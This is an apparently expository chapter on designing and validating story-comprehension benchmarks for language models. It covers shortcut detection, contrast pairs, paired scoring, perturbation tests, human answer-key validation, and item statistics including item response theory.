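BenchMarker, the toolkit that Balepur and colleagues used to look for writing flaws in 12 benchmarks, has a rule for distinguishing shallow cues from inference. It gives three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) only the options and asks them to choose an answer and guess the question. BenchMarker flags an item for shortcuts if the models choose the correct answer but guess a question that differs in meaning from the original, with a majority vote settling disagreements. It doesn't flag the item if they guess the right question, on the assumption that they answered by inference.

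The rule makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Models could answer 83% of its items from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. The gap is plausible because a model that knows the facts can often pick out the one true statement and infer the question from it.

GPT-5 decides whether a guessed question matches the real one, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of items. Labeling every item free of shortcuts would have agreed with them on 64%. The rule also can't separate shallow cues from lucky guesses, and better judging wouldn't fix that. As with the filter on RECON's questions, at least two of three blind guessers would be right on about 16% of four-option items if they guessed at random, and most of the questions they made up wouldn't match the real ones. BenchMarker flagged 12% of MMLU's items. Some of those surely contain cues, but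 a flag is weak evidence that any particular item does.

The flagged items were not generally easier, either. When ten models answered with the questions included, they averaged 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest, with each benchmark weighted equally. If the models had relied heavily on shallow cues, we would expect higher scores on the items with those cues, unless those items were harder in other ways. Removing the flagged items also left the ranking of the models unchanged.

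The 12 benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, and BenchMarker's rule doesn't suit a reading test without changes. A model may correctly guess from the options for an item about Mara that the question is why she lied, without reading the story. BenchMarker would let that item pass, but a reading test should count it as guessable.

A designer could adapt the idea by giving a model only the question and options, then asking it to choose an answer and describe the story's likely events. If it picks the key and describes roughly the right events, either the item gives away the plot or the plot is predictable, so the writer should reword the question or change the story. If it picks the key but describes the wrong events, it probably guessed luckily or used a cue in the options. Testing other models would help distinguish luck from a cue, and if there is a cue, the writer should rewrite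 the options. If the story is already public, a correct description may also come from memorization.

### Shortcuts that need the story

A no-story score close to chance can also be misleading. The guesser may have been weak, or the shortcut may work only when the story is present.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case by adding a code letter to each sentence in SNLI's sentence pairs. The two letters together gave the answer. For example, A in the first sentence meant "true" if the second had B, "neither" if it had D and "false" if it had F. The other letters worked the same way, so no single letter favoured any answer. A model could get every example right by learning nine pairs of letters, and testing it on either sentence alone would not reveal the code.

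They then looked for something similar in the real data. BERT scored 70.1% with only the second sentence of each pair, 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the first sentence, and 88.3% with both full sentences. The 4.5-point gain from the noun amounts to 15% of the examples that BERT had missed without it. In one of these, the noun is "camera" and the second sentence describes the young boy as crying. The correct answer is "false", because the boy in the full first sentence is smiling at the camera.

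Feng and colleagues say the extra noun looks useless to a person, but "camera" is a little useful because children facing a camera are often smiling. A model that relies on it will be wrong about a child who cries when someone takes his picture. A test that hides the whole first sentence would not detect this shortcut.

The most obvious shortcut of this kind in a story test is word matching, which scored 58% on MCTest. When Berzak and colleagues tried it, it scored 34% on RACE and 27% to 28% on OneStopQA, whose writers had tried to keep the passage's wording out of the correct answers.

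That precaution can create the opposite shortcut. If writers always paraphrase the correct option and let the distractors borrow words from the story, a program can answer by picking the option that shares the *fewest* words with the story. Without the story, the program would have nothing to compare and would score at chance, so the test would appear to require reading. A designer should test both the rule that picks the option with the most shared words and the rule that picks the one with the fewest, and revise the options if either rule scores much better than chance.

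In *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) took 37,023 questions from six existing reading sets, including RACE and MCTest, and removed the 33,827 that Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o could answer without the document. They then asked four models to answer the remaining questions and list the sentences that supported each answer.

GPT-4o gave the right answer with the wrong sentence on 2.3% of questions that needed one sentence of evidence, and with the wrong set of sentences on 18.3% of questions that needed several. For the other three models, the second figure ranged from 12.8% to 22.5%. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that models use shortcuts when they can't find all the evidence.

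Some of these cases may not reflect shortcuts. A model had to list exactly the expected sentences, so one extra or missing sentence counted as an error, which is more likely with a longer list. The expected sentences were also not always certain. When three people checked a sample of the test's material, all three judged an example valid only 81% of the time. A model may also use a sentence without listing it. But if even part of the 18.3% reflects real shortcuts, removing every question that two strong models could answer without the text did not eliminate all shortcuts.

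## Changing the story, the options or the model to see whether the answer changes

Editing the story can reveal many shortcuts that a no-story test misses. The model's answer should change when an edit changes why a character acted, and stay the same when an edit changes only a name. A model has to pass both kinds of test, because one that always gives the same answer will pass every test of the second kind.

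### A different third sentence

Span ablation removes the sentence that holds the evidence. An edit can go further and replace that sentence with one that makes another option correct. Here is the story about Mara's concert ticket with a new third sentence:

> Jonas gave his sister Mara his only concert ticket. The neighbour said her daughter would be singing and she could not get in. When Mara reached the hall, the ticket was gone from her coat. When Jonas asked about the concert, Mara said she had lost the ticket.

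In the original story, Mara slipped the ticket under the neighbour's door. The question is still why she said she had lost it, and the options are the same.

| Option | Original story | Edited story |
|---|---|---|
| She had given it away | Correct | Wrong |
| Jonas wanted the ticket back | Wrong | Wrong |
| The neighbour's daughter was singing | Wrong | Wrong |
| The ticket had gone missing | Wrong | Correct |

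A model that ignores the story and gives the same answer both times must get at least one version wrong. A program that matches words gets both wrong, because it chooses the option about the neighbour's daughter, which repeats most of a sentence found in both versions. The options should appear in the same order each time, or a model that always picks A could be right twice by luck.

The two stories form a *contrast pair*. The tester can then make harmless changes to both, such as renaming the characters or turning the concert into a play, and check that neither answer changes.

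Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed this method for language tests in 2020, under the name *contrast sets*. Test builders make small edits to their items by hand, usually changing the correct answer, and check whether a model gets every item in a set right. *MOCHA* (2020) uses the same idea to check programs that mark written answers. Its designers wrote 200 pairs of similar answers to test whether a marking program gives the better answer in each pair the higher score. A designer who drops the options and marks answers automatically could use such pairs to test the marking program.

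### Scoring in pairs

In *paired scoring*, a model gets credit only if it answers both halves of a pair correctly. This greatly reduces what it can gain by guessing. Suppose each pair consists of one true claim and one false claim about a story:

| How the model guesses | Claims right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for each claim | 50% | 25% |
| Gives both claims the same answer | 50% | 0% |
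| Sees both claims, knows that one is true, and flips a coin | 50% | 50% |

With four options, as in the Mara pair, a model that guesses at random for each version gets both right one time in 16.

A tester cannot work out the paired score from the scores on the two halves alone. If a model gets a fraction *a* of the true claims right and a fraction *b* of the false ones, the fraction of pairs it gets right can be anywhere from *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *a* and *b*. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that every value in this range is possible. A model that scores 80% on each half could get between 60% and 80% of the pairs right, so the tester has to keep the results for each pair.

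*SciTrue* (2026), which describes a system for checking scientific claims, gives an example of the hazard in the last row of the table. It reports a gain of 21 points from exploiting the fact that one claim in each pair was supported and the other refuted. To prevent this, a tester can put each claim in a separate prompt. The tester can also include some pairs in which both claims have the same answer, so that a system that sees the whole test can't safely assume the answers differ.

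### True and false claims about new novels

The best-known story test with paired scoring is NoCha, which Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) describe in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They built it from 67 books, nearly all novels published in 2023 or 2024, and recruited 23 people to write claims about books they had already read. For each pair, the recruit wrote a true claim about the events or characters, then a false one about the same matter. A model receives the whole book and one claim, and has to say whether the claim is true.

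One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for a poison. A reader who missed this can still label both claims correctly by remembering that she failed, so even this pair doesn't test whether the reader knows why.

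To check the labels, Karpinska and colleagues hired six more people, each of whom had read one of the books. They agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%. That figure is for single claims, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which are for pairs. If the 152 claims made up 76 complete pairs, the readers matched both labels in 72 to 74 of them, or 95% to 97%.

These were the scores of the six closed models in 2024. Each model was tested only on books short enough to fit in its context window.

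| Model | True claims right | False claims right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% |

GPT-4o judged each claim separately and got about 77% of them right. But in 258 of its 617 pairs (42%), it called two contradictory claims both true or both false. It called the true claim false and the false claim true in only 15 pairs.

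The five open-weight models all scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, mostly because they favoured one answer. With a simple prompt, Gemma-10M accepted most claims as true, so it judged 78% of the true claims correctly but only 19% of the false ones, and it got both claims right in 7.5% of pairs.

Unlike the Mara pair, NoCha's pairs keep the book the same and change the claim, so a model could get both claims right without the book if false claims tend to sound different from true ones, as the wrong endings did in the Story Cloze Test. When GPT-4o received only the five passages that best matched each claim, it got 28.2% of pairs right, barely above chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4o called most claims false when it had so little evidence, and this could have hidden a cue in the wording.

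Paired scoring also can't guarantee that a model was right for the right reason. Three members of the team checked the models' explanations for books they had read. When the models labelled a claim correctly, their explanations still contained errors in 17% of cases for Claude 3 Opus, 22% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped a character dispose of a body, but supported its answer with a partly invented quotation.

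By February 2025, the leading score had risen to 67.4%, from OpenAI's o1-preview (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025, *CLIPPER*). That model is now old too, so its score is a poor guide to how today's best models would do. *PonsRAG* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.2% on NoCha for a system that finds relevant passages and gives them to GPT-4o-mini. This score isn't comparable with o1-preview's because it is the share of single claims judged correctly rather than of pairs, and random guessing would score 50%. It also covers only the 126 publicly released claims, which are about four classic novels that models have probably seen in training. If those claims form complete pairs, the system could have got anywhere from 44% to 71% of the pairs right.

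### What pairs cost and how edits go wrong

NoCha cost $3,330 to create, or a little over $3 per pair of claims. The cost was low because the writers had already read the books, and they usually produced six to ten pairs an hour. Running the closed models on it cost more, about $8,000, because each claim came with a whole novel. Running models on a pair of short stories is much cheaper, but somebody has to write the second version and check the answer key for both.

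Pham and colleagues had Claude write pairs of true and false claims from book summaries and chapter outlines, at about five cents per claim, compared with $1.70 for a claim by a NoCha writer. They checked 66 of these claims by hand and found no errors in 83%. When Claude worked from the full text of the books instead, only 27% of 52 claims had no errors. One faulty "false" claim from the full-text method said that Anne, the heroine of *Anne of the Island*, rejected three proposals because she didn't love the men. Pham and colleagues judged that this wasn't entirely false, since she either didn't love them or wasn't yet aware of her feelings.

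They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 16,000 machine-written claims. Its paired score on new claims of the same kind rose from 28% to 76%, but its score on NoCha rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%. They attribute the difference to NoCha's writers asking about details that the outlines leave out. The model may also have learned how Claude tends to phrase false claims, which would help on the machine-written claims but not on NoCha. Either way, a high score on machine-written pairs is weak evidence of how a model would do on pairs written by people.

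Edits can introduce new cues. In the edited Mara story, the word "gone" appears in both the new sentence and the correct option. A writer could remove this cue by changing the sentence to "When Mara reached the hall, her coat pocket was empty." The neighbour's remark is a subtler cue. In the original, it gives Mara a reason to part with the ticket, but in the edited version it explains nothing. If every edited story had an unused detail like this, a model trained on such pairs could learn that an unused detail means the ordinary explanation is correct. The writer can prevent this by sometimes starting from the ordinary version and editing it into the surprising one, and by including an unused detail in both versions.

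### Changes that should make no difference

Adding text that is irrelevant to a question should not change the answer. Karpinska and colleagues tested this with four short-story collections, giving models either the one story a claim was about or the whole book. Claude 3 Opus's paired score was up to 44.5 points lower with the whole book, while the Gemini models' scores stayed fairly steady.

In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to 709 fables and short tales, mostly from the Western tradition. The task is to choose a fable's moral from five options. In one fable, a wolf promises a crane a reward for pulling a bone out of his throat, then tells her that getting her head back unharmed is reward enough. The moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. Two of the wrong options are morals of other fables, one altered to mention the characters' traits.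 A language model wrote the other two, one from the characters' traits alone and one from the opening of the fable.

Marcuzzo and colleagues then replaced characters with similar ones, such as a jackal for a fox, or gave them extra traits. They also added empty sentences, such as "A fact is a fact", at the beginning or end. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Change to the fable | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
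|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Characters replaced | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Traits added | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Empty sentence at the beginning | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Empty sentence at the end | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| Empty sentences at both ends | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| All of these | 71.7% | 63.1% |

Replacing the characters made little difference, so the models weren't simply matching a fox or a crane to a remembered moral. Adding empty sentences lowered accuracy more, but Marcuzzo and colleagues also added a wrong moral to the options to match each sentence. "It is what it is", for example, might come with "Accept things as they are". With sentences at both ends of the story, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.3 points, and it chose one of the added morals 7.8% of the time. Nearly all of the drop may therefore come from the added options.

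Marcuzzo and colleagues removed sentences that could change a fable's meaning, and they take the drops in accuracy as a sign that models rely on memory and on the text's first and last words. But many printed fables end with their moral, so a reader has some reason to treat a general remark in the last line as the point of the story. Giving the altered fables to human readers would show how many of them also choose the inserted moral.

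These edits also don't distinguish a model that understood the fable from one that has memorised it. A model that recognises the fable of the wolf and the crane even with different animals can give the memorised moral every time, so its answers look stable. To detect this, the tester has to change the plot. If the wolf pays the crane what he promised, "Expect no reward for serving the wicked" no longer fits, and a model that still chooses it is probably answering from memory.

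### Reordering the options and removing the key

Reordering the options shouldn't change which one the model picks either. If a tester puts the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and gives credit only when the model is right every time, a model that always picks A gets no credit. Marcuzzo and colleagues found that relabelling the options had little effect overall, although some open-weight models favoured certain labels.

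A harsher test replaces the correct answer with "None of the other options". A model that picked the correct answer because it fitted the story should now pick this option, while one that picks whatever sounds best will choose one of the wrong answers. On MORABLES, this change lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 30.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.8% to 17.3%.

The drop doesn't show that the models had misunderstood most of the fables. Marcuzzo and colleagues also had the models judge each moral separately as true or false. When GPT-4o wrongly chose a moral over "none", it had judged that moral true in 79% of cases, compared with 62% for Claude. In the remaining cases, the model chose a moral it had judged false on its own, which suggests a bias against answering "none".

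The separate judgements also show that the models accepted too many morals. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the correct morals, but almost half of the morals it accepted were wrong. Its overall accuracy on these judgements was 81%, only slightly above the 80% it would have scored by calling every moral false. Some of the morals counted as wrong may have been reasonable, since people often draw more than one lesson from a fable.

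The "none" test is more informative when the story contradicts each distractor. In the original Mara story, a reader can still reject "The ticket had gone missing" after the option "She had given it away" is removed, because Mara put the ticket under a door. "None of the other options" should also be a wrong answer in other items, or a model could score well by choosing it whenever it appears.

### Asking again in other words

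A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so a single correct answer may be luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measures this with tasks that people find easy. A common score for repeated tries, *pass@k*, counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* tries is correct. Kelly and colleagues instead use *pass^k*, which requires every try to be correct, and they apply the same rule to families of closely related questions. With four blind guesses at a four-option question, the chance of passing is 68% under *pass@k* but only 0.4% under *pass^k*.

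Kelly and colleagues found that leading models from several companies still fail some of these tasks. The tasks test basic skills with text and images, such as identifying colours, so the results don't show how reliably the same models would answer questions about a story. Dunietz and colleagues did use stories in their small test, and XLNet's score fell by almost half when it had to answer every wording of a question correctly.

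For the Mara story, a tester could also ask "What made Mara tell Jonas that the ticket was lost?" and give credit only if the model answers both wordings correctly. But consistent answers aren't enough, because a model that always chooses the longest option is also consistent. Combining rewordings with contrast pairs addresses this problem but makes the scoring strict. If careful readers got each of eight related questions right 97% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would get all eight right only 78% of the time. A model's score under such a rule should be compared with a human score under the same rule, not with human accuracy on individual questions.

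### Switching off parts of the model

All of these tests change what a model reads. In their October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues instead kept the questions the same and changed the model, by switching off internal features associated with stories. A *feature* is a pattern in the model's internal activity that tends to appear with a certain kind of text. To find these features, they used short passages rated for how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vividly the passage creates a world. They picked the features whose activity correlated most strongly with these ratings, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B, and set them to zero.

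The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, beyond the change from switching off the same number of random features. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, served as a comparison. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| CosmosQA | −2.8 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |

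Accuracy fell only slightly on CosmosQA, which asks about causes and results in accounts of everyday events. But it fell on both story tests and not on the science questions, so the features seem to matter more for questions about stories than for questions in general.

Behavioural tests such as contrast pairs can show that a model's answer depends on the story, but not which parts of the model produce the answer. If switching off a feature inside the model lowers accuracy, that feature was contributing to the answers.

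It is less clear what these features represent. One experiment suggests that some relate to characters. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a rider who swerved to avoid a car and fell. When the features most closely tied to characters were switched off, it wrote general advice on bicycle repair. But the automatic descriptions of many features mention punctuation and sentence endings, so some may respond to the style of stories rather than their events. In Llama, switching off the features hurt story completion more than switching off random ones in English, but not in Russian, Chinese or Hindi. If the features tracked events in general, we would expect them to matter in those languages too.

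The comparison with random features is also imperfect, because Liu and colleagues matched the number of features but not how much each one contributed. Switching off features that are highly active during a story may disrupt the model more than switching off ones that are mostly inactive. They also acknowledge a circularity in using story tasks to show that a model's representation of narrative helps it make sense of events. Both models are small, so the results may not hold for the much larger models people now use.

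Contrast pairs could make such an experiment more informative. The two Mara stories have the same options and almost the same style, so a model can't get both right by judging which option sounds natural. If switching off the features lowered the paired score but left the model able to answer simple questions, such as who gave Mara the ticket, that would be better evidence that the features help it work out why she said she had lost the ticket.

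## Checking the test against human readers

Editing a story can show whether a model's answers depend on it, but the results mean little if the answer key is wrong. To check the key, a designer needs people who have read the story. They can also find faulty items, measure how hard each item is, and provide a human score to compare models with. These four jobs need different conditions. Readers who help decide the correct answers should have as much time as they want, while a time limit can show which questions take more than a quick search. Readers who helped decide the answers can't provide the human score, because they would be marked partly against their own answers.

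### Settling the key

Pang and colleagues gave most of these jobs to different people when they built QuALITY, their multiple-choice test on long texts. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it.

A separate group of people answered the questions. To join it, applicants read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten questions, two of which were deliberately ambiguous. They had to answer nearly all of the other eight correctly and spot at least one of the ambiguous ones. Of the 148 applicants, 45 passed.

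Three of these readers (five for the questions reserved for development and testing) read each text without a time limit and answered all 20 questions. For each question, they also said whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text they needed to answer it, and which wrong option was most tempting. The answer with the most votes became the key, and the writer's answer counted as one vote. Pang and colleagues dropped a question if no answer won more than half the votes, or if most readers called it ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions, or 88%.

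The vote differed from the writer's answer on 274 questions, or about one in 28. A test that only its writer has answered probably has some keyed answers that careful readers would reject.

The readers agreed partly because of how they were paid and screened. Readers earned 50 cents for each question on which they matched the majority, and Pang and colleagues removed 11 readers for low accuracy. When a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text, someone else redid the work. These rules discourage careless answers, but they also give a thoughtful reader with an unusual interpretation a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose.

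### Measuring difficulty with a time limit

Five more readers answered each question under time pressure. They read the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to answer. If most of the five got a question wrong, Pang and colleagues classed it as hard. Hard questions make up 49.9% of the final set. Writers earned an extra $1.20 for each hard question that the untimed readers judged sound, so making a question hard by making it vague earned them no bonus.

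A question that someone can answer by searching for a name probably doesn't require much understanding of the story. But the label has weaknesses. The timed readers got better at searching, and their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so early questions were more likely to count as hard. A simple fact can also be hard to find in 40 seconds if it is in the middle of a long text and the question contains no useful search term. The time limit has to suit the length of the story, since 40 seconds is enough to read a very short one in full.

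Some hard questions may simply be less clear. Untimed readers called hard questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for other questions.

### Three readers' votes and one reader's score

To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions about 20 texts. The majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of the questions overall, including 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

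These scores are for panels of three, and a typical reader would probably score lower alone, because two readers can outvote a third who makes a mistake. If each reader is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Readers who were each right 84.5% of the time would then reach 93.5% as a panel. But readers tend to make mistakes on the same questions, which makes voting less useful, so the average reader's score was probably between these two figures. The readers whose votes settled the answer key agreed with it 91.2% of the time individually, but that figure is too high because their own votes counted towards the key.

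A model that answers each question once should be compared with the average single reader. Taking the majority answer from three runs wouldn't make the model comparable with a panel of three readers, because a model is likely to repeat a mistake across runs more often than three people would make the same one.

### Online readers, laboratory readers and the ceiling

Whether a model appears to beat people can depend on which people are tested. Berzak and colleagues tested people on their OneStopQA news questions and on RACE's exam questions. Three people recruited online answered each question and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Twelve university students then answered 36 questions each in a laboratory, half from each set.

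| | OneStopQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Online readers | 80.7% | 74.8% |
| Laboratory readers | 95.3% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa | 86.0% | 82.9% |
| Items that all three judges called invalid | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Estimated human ceiling | 97.9% | 88.8% |

RoBERTa scored higher than the online readers and lower than the students on both sets, so whether it did better than humans depends on which group it is compared with.

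The online readers' mistakes give some idea of why they did worse than the students. One of the four answers to each OneStopQA question sounds plausible but has no support in the passage. People guessing without the passage chose it 27.5% of the time, while online readers with the passage chose it 2.2% of the time. Even if everyone who chose it had ignored the passage, only about 8% of the answers (2.2 ÷ 27.5) would have come from people who weren't reading. That would explain about 5 points of the 15-point gap between the online readers and the students. The rest is more likely due to hasty reading, or to the students being better readers.

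The last two rows of the table come from a separate group of online judges. They saw the passage, question and options, and said whether the item had one correct answer, several or none. All three judges found fault with 18.3% of the RACE items, whereas RACE's designers had estimated that 5.5% were invalid.

Berzak and colleagues used these judgements to estimate the *human ceiling*, the highest score that careful readers can reach given the flaws in the items. The ceiling is an average over all items, in which a valid item counts as 1. An invalid item counts as 1 divided by the average number of answers the judges accepted, because a reader who understood the passage would still have to guess among them. A judge who finds no correct answer counts as having accepted all four. If the three judges accept two, two and three answers, the average is 7/3 and the item counts as 3/7, or 0.43.

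The students' 84.7% on RACE is only about four points below the ceiling, so most of the marks they lost were probably due to flawed items. A model that scored 95% would be well above the ceiling, and might have learned the question writers' habits or seen the answers in training.

The ceiling is approximate. An item counts as valid unless all three judges object, so the estimate is too high if some of the remaining items are also flawed. The estimate may also be too low, because a reader who finds two answers acceptable may still be able to tell which one the writer had in mind.

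### A checklist for revising items

For each question in the OneStopQA pilot, half of the 32 readers saw a simplified version of the article. Berzak and colleagues' full list of reasons for revising an item was:

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| More than 60% choose the key before reading | The item is guessable |
| Fewer than 50% choose the key after reading | The question or options are faulty |
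| More than 95% choose the key after reading | The item is too easy |
| More than 30% choose the same distractor after reading | The distractor is faulty |
| The share choosing any answer differs by more than 30 points between the two versions of the text | The item may suit only one version |

With 32 readers, an item counts as too easy if at most one gets it wrong. This rule makes sense for a test meant to separate good readers from weak ones. A test for models should keep some of these items because, as Dunietz and colleagues warned, a model may fail questions that people find obvious.

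The last rule needs more readers than the others. With 16 people per version, a difference between the two versions can have a standard error of up to 18 points, so a 30-point gap may be due to chance.

Expert reviewers can't replace this kind of trial. Davison and colleagues had six teachers review the stories for MOCCA, a test in which children choose a story's missing sentence. The teachers saw the stories with that sentence put back, and often said that the story didn't need it. Sometimes they were right, but in most cases the ending made no sense without the event that the sentence described. Davison and colleagues suspect that the teachers made the inference so automatically that they didn't notice it.

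### Difficulty, discrimination and distractors

With more readers, a designer can calculate three standard statistics for each item. Suppose 90 people take a test that includes the question of why Mara said she had lost the ticket. The designer ranks them by their scores on the other items and divides them into three groups of 30. These results are invented:

| Option | Lowest 30 | Middle 30 | Highest 30 | All 90 |
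|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had given it away (key) | 9 | 18 | 27 | 54 |
| Jonas wanted the ticket back | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| The neighbour's daughter was singing | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| The ticket had gone missing | 12 | 6 | 1 | 19 |

An item's *difficulty* is the share of readers who get it right, here 54 out of 90, or 60%, so a higher figure means an easier item. Its *discrimination* is how well it separates strong readers from weak ones. The simplest measure is the highest group's accuracy minus the lowest group's, here 90% − 30%, or 0.60. An item that everyone gets right has a discrimination of zero. If strong readers do worse than weak ones, the discrimination is negative, and the first thing to check is whether the answer key is wrong.

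*Distractor analysis* shows which readers choose each wrong option. Twelve of the weakest readers but only one of the strongest chose "The ticket had gone missing", so that option helps separate weak readers from strong ones. Few readers chose the option about the singing daughter, and replacing it might improve the item.

Suppose instead that 11 of the strongest readers had chosen "Jonas wanted the ticket back" and only 18 had chosen the keyed answer. The item's discrimination would still be positive, at 0.30, but a distractor that strong readers choose more often than weak readers do may be a second correct answer.

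Davison and colleagues used similar statistics to revise MOCCA. They also checked for items that were harder for one group of children than for another group with the same overall skill, comparing boys with girls and Hispanic with white children. Each comparison flagged four of the 360 items. Chance alone would flag about 18 per comparison at the usual 5% level, so there was little sign of bias, but they replaced all eight items.

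### Item response theory

The share of readers who get an item right depends on who takes the test. A question that 60% of ten-year-olds answer correctly may be trivial for adults. *Item response theory* deals with this by placing readers and items on the same scale. In a common version, the probability that a reader gets an item right is

> *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the reader's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination, and *c* is the chance that a very weak reader gets it right. In this theory, a higher difficulty value does mean a harder item.

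The *MOCCA Computerized Adaptive Test Technical Manual* (Davison, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) set *c* at 0.24, and its items had an average *a* of about 2. On such an item, a reader whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62% chance of being right. The chance rises to 91% for a reader one unit higher on the scale, which is roughly the typical spread among the children, but only to 99% for a reader two units higher. An item is therefore most useful for distinguishing between readers whose ability is close to its difficulty, and a test made up of items that are easy for all good models can't show which of them is best.

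The theory also lets a computer choose each item based on the reader's answers so far. In a study of 2,563 children, those who took this adaptive version of MOCCA answered 15 items on average and took 17 minutes, compared with 24 items and 25 minutes for the fixed version. The adaptive version still measured comprehension more precisely.

Davison and colleagues also used the theory to reconsider how many options an item should have. They wrote 25 items, each in a three-option and a five-option form. The five-option forms were harder, distinguished better between strong and weak readers, and were less open to guessing. The extra options were a second paraphrase and a second elaboration, so they covered more of the mistakes that children make. The usual advice that three options are enough may therefore not apply when a writer can think of four good distractors.

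The theory is harder to use when the test-takers are models, because there are fewer of them. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking story comprehension ability of large language model*, built a Chinese test of 3,400 questions about fables and analysed it using ten models' results. Only 2.2% of the items had negative discrimination, which they took as proof of high quality. But ten test-takers are far too few to estimate three properties of each item reliably. Two of the ten were also much weaker than the rest, so almost any reasonable item would separate them from the others. The resulting ranking of the models barely differed from a ranking by plain accuracy.

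### Whether wrong answers identify a type of reader

If each distractor represents a particular mistake, the pattern of wrong answers might show what kind of help a reader needs. MOCCA's designers tested this idea on thousands of children. In one of the test's practice stories, Janie goes to the store with her father because she wants a treat. She has saved some money, the store has lots of candy, and at the end she is happy. The correct missing sentence says that she chose her favourite candy bar. The paraphrase repeats that she wanted to go to the store, and the elaboration says that her father was upset with her choice. The elaboration is an imperfect distractor because it implies that Janie did choose something. In theory, children who mostly choose paraphrases stick too closely to the text, while those who mostly choose elaborations add too much of their own.

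The number of correct answers on MOCCA is a sound measure. After a pilot with 929 children, Davison and colleagues gave the test to 3,721 children from over 50 schools in 13 states. The number correct had a *reliability*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently a test ranks people, above 0.92 on every form. When 196 children in a later sample took the same form twice, their two scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the grade. The number correct also correlated at 0.57 to 0.67 with an English test used by several states, and at 0.46 to 0.56 with the matching mathematics test. MOCCA is therefore more closely related to reading than to mathematics, but the gap is small, so the score probably also reflects abilities that help with both.

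The evidence for types of reader is much weaker. When children took the same form twice, their preference between paraphrases and elaborations the first time correlated only 0.07 to 0.22 with their preference the second time, according to the manual's table. The manual's text gives slightly higher figures. The number of correct answers alone predicted with 76% accuracy whether third-graders would fall short on the state English test. Separating their errors into paraphrases, elaborations and unanswered items raised the accuracy to 78%.

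Davison and colleagues suggest that children's preferences may change as they learn to read. But Seipel, Carlson and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Manual 2022*, found a similar problem in the college version, which 1,614 people took. The preference correlated at 0.64 between two sittings, but at only 0.14 when people took a different form the second time, and the lower correlation could easily be chance. If people were paraphrasers or elaborators, their preference should carry over to new items.

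The results are weak partly because there is little data on each student. The college students made only six or seven errors each, on average. Seipel and colleagues classify someone as a paraphraser only if their wrong answers are at least nine times as likely for a person who leans towards paraphrases as for one who leans towards elaborations. The rule for elaborators is the reverse, and other weak readers get no label. This makes hasty labels less likely, but nobody can check how often the labels are right, because each reader's true type is unknown.

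Typical mistakes should be easier to identify in models than in children, because models can answer far more questions. But a model that answers 95% of items correctly makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 items, and with 50 errors, the share of any one type has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. A designer can split the items into halves and check whether the model chooses the same kind of distractor most often in both.

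### A human score that models can be compared with

Many tests are published without a human score, or without an explanation of how it was obtained. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of questions about images. Just over half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one report stated a time limit.

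They then showed how much such details matter by having 153 people answer questions about 960 images. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 scored above 66.9%, but only six scored above 81.0%.

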